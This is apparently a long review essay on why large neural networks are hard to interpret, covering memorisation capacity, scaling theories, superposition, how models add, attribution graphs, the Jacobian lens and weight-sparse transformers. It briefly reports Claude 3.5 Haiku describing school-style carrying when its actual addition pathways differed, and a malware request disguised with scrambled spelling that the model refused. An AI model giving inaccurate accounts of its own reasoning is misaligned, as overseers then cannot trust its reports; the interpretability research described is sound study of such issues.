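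## Why complex tasks produce intricate solutions

Addition modulo 113 has a short general method, and training found one that people could decode, but nobody knows a short method for predicting text. Gyges argues that this difference could make large networks impossible to understand. Networks tend to find the simplest solution they can, but the simplest solution to a complex problem may still be too complex for anyone to hold in their mind.

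The argument has three steps:

- Training favours the simplest solution that does well.
- Doing well at some tasks takes a great deal of information that nobody can derive from anything shorter.
- Every solution that does well contains this information, so even the simplest one is long.

The second step alone is enough to conclude that the solution is long. The preference for simplicity matters because, without it, a trained network could be far more complicated than its task requires.

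### Counting answer sheets

Suppose a network has to answer N yes-or-no questions whose answers are unrelated, as if someone had tossed a coin for each. There are 2ᴺ possible answer sheets. A network with P weights of b bits each has 2^(Pb) possible settings, and each setting produces one answer sheet. To be capable of getting any sheet right, the network needs at least as many settings as there are sheets, so

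Pb ≥ N

Storing the answers to a million yes-or-no questions therefore takes a million bits, or 62,500 weights of 16 bits. A network that may get 10% of the answers wrong still needs about 531,000 bits. No architecture or training method can reduce these requirements. Some answer sheets have short descriptions, such as "yes to everything", but fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the sheet itself.

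Text contains many facts of this kind. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hacking contest at a Chinese university that began in 2014. That year can't be worked out by reasoning. Someone who knows only that it falls within a range of about 500 years needs nine bits of information to identify it.

Li tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on questions of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Other researchers, however, have found that the size needed for a given score on standard benchmarks halves every three and a half months. This suggests that better training can fit a skill such as reasoning into fewer weights, but not a collection of obscure facts. The relation between size and accuracy is probably less regular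 than these results suggest, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

### How much a weight can hold

The bound gives the number of bits a network must store, but not how many bits training can fit into each weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together take about 46.6 bits to specify. The networks stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

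Others have used data with no meaning. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model reads). Each sequence contained 704 bits, and they calculated how much the trained network shortened the description of its data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) stored random tokens in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an existing language model. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random strings of 100 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* used random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest network that could learn every fact in a random set.

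| Study | What the networks stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.51 with 16-bit weights, 3.83 with 32-bit |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts (sets of 1,560 or more) | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter | 2.00 |
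| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits | 0.5 to 1 |

The figures vary partly because people trained the networks for different lengths of time and with different care, and partly because they counted different things. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, credited a network with all 100 bits of a string once it predicted 90% of them correctly, although by the bound above, storing about 53 bits would be enough to do that. All the figures are closer to lower bounds than to upper limits, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

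In Basareh and colleagues' networks, capacity is roughly proportional to size if we count all the weights. Their main result seems to contradict the table because it measures size by width alone. They found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so its capacity grows exponentially with width. This leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each person or thing that the facts mention. To learn 49,920 facts, the network needed a width of 19 and had only 4,617 weights outside the embedding table. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of those weights, which is far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has 99% of the weights.

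These figures also show that a language model cannot simply memorise its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. In their experiments on real text, networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to do better on new text. One explanation is that a full network can lower its loss further only by finding patterns that many passages share.

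### Long descriptions that are easy to follow

Size alone doesn't make a network unintelligible. A telephone directory holds millions of bits, yet anyone can understand it, because a reader can look up one entry without knowing the others.

Some networks that store random data resemble a directory. Nguyen and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer on a set of random strings, then on a new set, and the network forgot the old one. They then restored the earlier weights of its MLP, the layers of neurons that follow attention, but kept the newer attention weights. Without further training, the network again predicted the old strings better than chance. The attention heads had learned a general way of identifying the input string, and the MLP stored the contents.

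This general part also made later memorising faster. Networks that had already memorised many strings needed fewer presentations to learn new ones, and the largest one-layer network, with 57 million weights, learned some strings after one presentation. A person could describe such a network by explaining how the lookup works and where the contents are stored, without reading the contents.

A system is much harder to understand when its parts interact. If each of ten switches controls its own lamp, ten lines describe the whole system. If every lamp instead depends on all ten switches in some arbitrary way, each lamp needs a table of 1,024 rows, and the effect of any one switch depends on the positions of the other nine. How well we can hope to understand a large network depends on which of these systems it resembles, and on whether the task or the training is responsible for the resemblance.

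### A task made of many skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers one account of what the task requires. It supposes that predicting text breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. In this model, some quanta are useful much more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first.

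Let k be a quantum's place in that order. The model assumes that the share of predictions that need it follows a power law,

pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

and that having it lowers the loss by the same amount on each of those predictions. After a network has learned n quanta, the loss it could still remove comes from all the rest. Adding up their shares gives

remaining loss ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the result is a neural scaling law. The smooth curve is then an average over a huge number of small jumps.

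In the Pythia family of language models, Michaud and colleagues measured α as about 0.083. At that value, a network would need about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve the remaining loss. Once a network has learned the common skills, it therefore has to learn a great many more, most of them rare, to keep improving.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" shows that the mechanism can work, using a task made of 500 separate parity problems, each on 3 of 100 bits, whose frequencies in the data followed a power law. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at a different training time or network size for each one. The average loss fell along a smooth power law, much as the paper's model predicts.

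The evidence from real language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, assuming that the model used the same mechanism for them. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the prediction, but it would also agree with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. The theory was therefore unlikely to fail this test.

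Language also doesn't divide as neatly as the parity problems. As models grew, their loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of dropping once. The quantisation model can explain this if most tokens need several quanta, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning may instead be gradual. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a related model in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model accurately predicts how loss falls with size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

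In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the order in which language models learn 91 small tasks, using copies of the models saved during training. The models had 410 million to 13 billion weights. They reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The agreement disappeared when the researchers measured each model against its own best score, so part of the pattern may reflect how hard the tasks are.

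They also found that models usually learn a combined task after its parts. For example, a model that can turn "write" into "WRITING" has generally already learned to produce "writing" and to use capitals. The original quantisation model treats skills as independent, but this result suggests that many are not. Such dependencies are fairly easy to understand, however, because one can explain the combined skill by naming its parts.

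The argument about length doesn't depend on discrete skills either. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from statistics of text alone. The number of distinct words in a text grows as a power law of its length. If the information in a text grows in the same way, a network with limited weights and data can capture only part of it, and the network's loss falls as a power law as weights and data are added. It is not yet known why language has this property.

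### More features than neurons

A network must also fit what it learns into a limited number of neurons. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a network detects, such as "this text is in French". A network would be much easier to interpret if it had one neuron per feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) showed why training often produces a different arrangement.

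Their toy model has to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the originals:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The smallest case has two features stored in a single number. Each feature is present with probability p and, when present, has a random strength between 0 and 1. One solution stores the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the outputs are correct, 0.8 and 0. If x₂ is 0.5 and x₁ is absent, h is −0.5 and the outputs are also correct, 0 and 0.5. The features interfere only when both are present. With strengths 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

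The alternative is to reserve the number for x₁ and always guess the average for x₂.

| Chance that a feature is present | Average error, shared number | Average error, reserved number |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 90% | 0.270 | 0.098 |

This kind of sharing, called superposition, is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Most features of text are far rarer than that, since few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge or contain Python code.

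Elhage and colleagues saw the same change when they trained networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

More dimensions leave room for far more overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. As a rough illustration, the network in Basareh and colleagues' largest experiment distinguished 16,640 people and things using only 19 numbers for each. That task is easier than reading text, though, because the network had to pick out only one answer at a time.

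The remaining interference increases the loss by an amount that depends on the model's width. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that this is a source of scaling laws. In their toy model with strong superposition, loss fell in inverse proportion to width, and they found roughly the same relation in several families of open language models.

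Superposition makes a network harder to read because each neuron responds to several unrelated features and each feature involves many neurons. It also lets the network use fewer weights than a wider network that stored the same features separately. A preference for compact solutions can therefore lead to less readable ones, which makes it less likely that simplicity bias will make large networks easy to understand. Nobody knows how far the toy model's results apply to language models, because its designers chose its features in advance and no such list exists for a language model.

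### Complications the task does not require

Language models also contain structure that seems to serve no purpose. Quanta Magazine describes models that use different procedures for variants of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary, and models with many separate clusters of components that do the same thing. Sometimes, when researchers switch off one part, other parts change to perform its function.

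Training can also fail to find a simplification that the data allow, unless its settings are tuned carefully. Basareh and colleagues made some sets of facts symmetric, so that if A is B's sibling, B is also A's sibling, and the network needs to store only one fact from each pair. When they carefully tuned many training settings, networks could learn the larger symmetric sets with a smaller width than random sets required. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, symmetric and random sets required the same width.

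*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) suggests that gradient descent has a general tendency to produce badly organised solutions. Its evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Visitors started with no target in mind, and over many generations the networks grew and began to draw recognisable things, including a skull.

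Kumar and colleagues then used SGD to train a network with the same layout as the evolved one to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked almost identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth or make one eye wink while the rest of the face stayed intact. Changing a weight in the trained network usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

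"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network has split one idea into unconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that it has mixed up things that should be separate. For example, a network can draw a symmetrical face by computing each pixel's distance from the centre line and using it to draw one eye, which appears on both sides. A fractured network can produce the same picture by drawing each eye separately, but it stores the eye twice, so changing one copy doesn't change the other.

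If large models have this fault, good scores would not reveal it, because the fractured network gets every pixel right. It might show up when someone trains the model further or uses it on unfamiliar problems. This is still a hypothesis. The comparison covers a handful of pictures and tiny networks, and the evolved networks had both a different search method and no fixed target. The visitors may also have favoured networks whose pictures varied in sensible ways. The experiment therefore shows that a much tidier solution exists, but not that gradient descent prevents networks from finding it.

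### How language models add

Addition is a good task for studying unnecessary intricacy because a short method exists. Children learn to add the last digits, carry if necessary and move left. A language model must learn to add from text that happens to contain sums. Three research groups have examined how models add in a single pass, without writing out the steps.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied several models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They found that roughly 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the model's accuracy. They also recorded which problems activated each neuron. Most of the important neurons followed simple rules, such as responding when the answer lay in a certain range or left a certain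 remainder, and each raised the scores of the answers that fitted its rule.

None of these rules gives the answer alone. For 36 + 59, one neuron might make answers in the nineties more likely and another might make answers ending in 5 more likely, and only 95 fits both. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. When they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum, accuracy on it fell more than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. They also found heuristics earlier in one model's training, and saw no sign of the late switch to a general method that occurs in networks trained on modular addition.

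In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, including the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, on adding numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number as a point lying approximately on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The models seemed to add by rotating around these circles, as in the clock method for modular addition.

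For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 steps places 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 steps, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position for 95. Neighbouring answers are only 3.6° apart on the 100-step circle, so it gives a rough answer, while the 10-step circle separates the last digits by 36°. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195, which have the same position on both circles.

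Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by replacing the model's internal state for a number with the point their formula gave. This worked nearly as well as inserting the real state. They did not fully explain how the layers of neurons combine the two numbers' helices into the helix for the sum, and the account fitted GPT-J better than Llama. GPT-J got only about 80% of the sums right, so either the method is imprecise or the model carries it out imprecisely.

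*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found parallel pathways. One estimated the rough size of the answer, around 92. Another worked only on the last digits and had in effect stored the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. The last-digit component was also active in very different settings, such as working out the year of a journal article from its volume number. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1, not these pathways.

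These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. For example, a neuron might read the circle for last digits and be active only near the position for 5. Someone who looks at that neuron alone will record the rule "the answer ends in 5", while someone who looks at the whole layer will see a circle. The rough and exact pathways in Claude also correspond fairly well to the larger and smaller circles. None of the studies found the addition method taught in school, but they used different models and techniques, so it is too early to say that all language models add in the same way.

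The school method is probably harder for gradient descent to find, though it may be shorter. Suppose 100 answers are equally likely. Learning only the first digit or only the last cuts the loss from 6.6 bits to 3.3, so a rule for either digit is useful before the other rule exists. Partly correct answers to a parity problem don't lower the loss at all. The school method also works from right to left, one step at a time, while these models had to produce the answer in one pass.

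The intricacy here comes less from addition itself than from learning it through a series of small improvements, in a network that must also learn many other tasks. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so a model that adds imperfectly is penalized very little in training.

### When nothing shorter will do

Gyges expects systems to get harder to understand as they improve. If a system is fully optimised and wastes nothing, "the map and the territory are the same size", and the only correct explanation of what it does is the whole system.

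Taken literally, this must be true, because a network with no waste has no shorter exact description. But existing networks have plenty of waste. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of their trained models to 8 bits without losing any stored knowledge, though rounding to 4 bits reduced the knowledge stored from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) deleted at least half the weights of language models that had around 175 billion, and the models predicted text almost as well as before. The duplicated components and missed symmetries described above also suggest that shorter solutions exist.

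Gyges may still be right about the trend. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that rounding the weights does more harm to models trained on more data, as we would expect if longer training uses up the spare capacity.

Compression also does little to make a model easier to understand. A model that stores 2 bits in each of its 7 billion weights would still contain 14 billion bits after perfect compression, and reading them at one per second would take about 440 years. Deleting half the weights leaves a smaller network that is just as hard to interpret, and a compressed file is usually harder to read than the original. Strong compression might increase superposition by forcing more features into fewer neurons.

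Gyges's argument is weaker when it moves from exact explanations to all correct ones. Simon and colleagues use the same image of a map to argue nearly the opposite. They say a map at full resolution would be as big as the world and of little use, so a theory should leave out detail on purpose. For example, a few circles describe much of how GPT-J adds, although the model has 6 billion weights. Likewise, one can explain how a telephone directory gives a particular number without reciting the rest of it, even if nobody could shorten the list of numbers.

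A partial explanation is reliable only if the parts it leaves out have little effect on the parts it describes. That is true of the directory and was roughly true of the network that memorised random strings. Gyges points out that when a language model writes a poem, every word depends on every word of the request, on the words already written and on billions of weights. Most of those influences may be too small to matter for any given word, but someone has to measure them to know.

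## How far intricate solutions can be understood

Any usable explanation of a large network leaves out most of the network, so researchers need a way to check whether the parts it includes are right. The explanation should match what the network does and how it does it, cover most of what affects the behaviour, and be short enough to use.

Explanations are hard to make both accurate and short, because each detail that adds accuracy also adds length. At one extreme, "It adds the two numbers" is a short description of how GPT-J handles sums, but it leaves out the method. At the other, a printout of the model's 6 billion weights covers everything, but nobody could use it.

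Researchers also change something inside the network, as they did with the modular-addition transformer, and check whether the explanation predicts the effect, because matching the outputs is not enough either. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls agreement between the predicted and actual effects mechanistic faithfulness. The paper measures it, along with coverage, for a method that Anthropic has used on its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

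### Separating the features

The method has to deal first with superposition, which makes single neurons respond to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes the activations x of one layer, converts them to a much longer list a, and rebuilds x from that list:

a = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Da

Each entry of a is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction in which that feature moves the activations. If the columns all have length 1, training minimises

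‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of a)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises having many active features or strongly active ones, so nearly all features are zero on any given word.

Without the second term, the same activations would have many equally good descriptions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (−1, 1.74) are twice the second direction, so the strengths (0, 2, 0) rebuild them. The three directions add up to zero, so (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5) rebuild them too. The three sets of strengths add up to 2, 5 and 17, so the penalty is smallest for the first description, which uses a single feature.

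To label a feature, researchers read passages of text that activate it strongly. The features they find depend partly on how many they look for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Looking for more features produced narrower ones. A general feature can also omit cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature might represent US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

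### Tracing one answer

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present but not how some of them produce others. Ameisen and colleagues studied this with a related tool called a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and predicted the layers' outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%. Their transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, 88 of them active on each token, and an error of about 11.5%.

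The features can replace the model's MLP neurons altogether. In the 18-layer model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the score.

A replacement that differs from the model half the time cannot be trusted to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

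1. They run the original model and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. They add the features' error at each layer back in as an "error node", which makes the totals match the original exactly.
3. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
4. They calculate each contribution as the earlier feature's activation times the weight of its link to the later one.
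5. They delete nodes and links that have little influence on the answer, and group related features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to others. For example, if a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its link to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If a "capital" feature contributes another 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input is 4, and the error node's eighth of it is unexplained.

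Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the addition of 36 and 59 in this way, also studied how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour Austin. A more direct path also led from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt names neither state, the changed answer is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

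The tradeoff between length and coverage is easy to measure in these graphs. The table shows what happened when Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for an invented acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining features account for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

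Cutting the graph to about a ninth of its size reduced its completeness by a third. Many other graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links after pruning, which makes them much harder to read than this one.

### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is a rough impression, not a measured rate. The examples they published are successes, and they stress that even these reveal only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

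One common cause of failure is that the method holds attention fixed. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", to features that are active just after option B. The graph omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step determines where attention goes. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. This helps, but the explanations are often still complicated because several attention heads can perform one function together.

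Attribution graphs can also fail on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when a feature's absence matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Explaining why it answers a question, or why it makes up an answer, may require knowing why those features stayed off.

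The links in the graphs match the original model fairly well over short distances. When the researchers switched off one feature at a time in that model, the effects on other features matched the graphs' ranking reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in both the original model and its corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

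Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked each two-digit addition feature against all 10,000 possible sums and found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from passages of text. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing answers ending in 5, when it actually represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Nobody can check a feature labelled "harmful request" this completely, because there is no list of every harmful request.

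Other groups can at least use the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Reading words the model has not written

A newer method gives up on tracing every step and looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each middle layer, they measured how small changes to the activations affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

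J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the table the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. These are words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens because J is a Jacobian matrix.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. The output contained only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones.

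About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they influence what the model reports much more than that share suggests. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of its representation of that item with the corresponding part for another item. Replacing the part made of word directions, which held 6–7% of the variation, put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

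Removing the strongest word directions barely affected tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, but the heaviest removal cut accuracy to almost zero on questions that need two steps of reasoning. It hurt performance on mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

A small and fairly readable part of the model carries much of its silent reasoning, but most of the model's work happens elsewhere. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. So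 it must also have stored the language in another form, which the lens did not pick up.

Neel Nanda led the study of addition modulo 113 and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He repeated the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In the same commentary, he separates methods that find a model's variables from those that find its algorithms, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. For instance, it can show that "Texas" is present, but not how the model got from "Dallas" to "Texas". He expects it to give many false positives and to miss concepts that do not correspond to a single token.

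### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

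They then looked for the smallest part of each network that could do each of 20 simple tasks, freezing everything else at its average value. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense network with the same loss on Python code.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuits did their tasks when the researchers froze the rest of the network, and the network did badly when they removed only the circuits.

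The circuit for nested lists gave a more demanding test. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets, so the network has to track how many are open. Gao and colleagues found that it does this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the network should confuse a long nested list with a flat one. The network did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Because the explanation predicted a new mistake, this result supports it much more convincingly than a fit to known behaviour would.

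Sparse networks are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding neurons while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, the researchers have not managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable models.

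The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day explaining each. Their account of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, is less complete than the other two. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that researchers could do some of this work one weight at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse networks have an understandable role by themselves, which is not true of dense networks.

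Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one to learn about dense models, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse counterparts only for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. They also accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

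### Hard searches and rival explanations

Even when a small circuit exists, finding the smallest one can be very hard. A network with 1,000 nodes has about 2 × 10²⁷ groups of 12 nodes. Checking all of them at a billion per second would take about 60 billion years.

A cleverer method might avoid checking every group. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are intractable for networks made of plain layers of neurons, which means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Many approximate versions are intractable too, although some less ambitious questions about circuits are tractable.

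These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Gao and colleagues gave each node an on-off switch and used gradient descent to find settings that kept both the circuit and its error small. This quickly produced circuits that people could study, but it left in some unnecessary nodes, which the researchers removed by hand. The method also does not guarantee the smallest possible circuit.

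There may also be several correct answers. Take a network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and the other is 0. One pair of neurons can compute this by comparing the inputs, and another by counting them:

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose the network averages A and B and answers "yes" when the average is above 0.25. If we switch off either pair, the answers stay correct. A researcher could therefore find two circuits that share no neurons, each of which reproduces the behaviour by a different method.

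Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that could reproduce the same behaviour, and some of these circuits had more than one possible interpretation. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one algorithm passed the usual tests, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

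This shows that the usual tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, though some explanations may still be better than others. In the example above, each circuit describes the network correctly but incompletely, because the network uses both methods. Extra tests can also rule out some explanations. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) could be read as detecting "x₁ is on and x₂ is off" or "x₁ is larger than x₂". These readings agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, but when x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2 the neuron is active, which fits only the second.

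Nobody can list every candidate explanation of a language model, so we cannot know how many competing explanations a published circuit has. The circuit can also depend on the researcher's choice of smallest unit, which may be a whole attention head, a single neuron, or a feature from a transcoder. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that different ways of doing the analysis can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

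### Carrying an explanation to another network

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. If they are right, explanations of one network might apply to others, and researchers might not have to start again with each release.

One way to test whether two networks represent items similarly is to compare each item's neighbours. We give both networks the same 1,000 items, find the ten items closest to each one in each network's activations, and score the fraction that appear on both lists. If a picture of a dog in one network and its caption in the other share four of their ten neighbours, the score is 0.4. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

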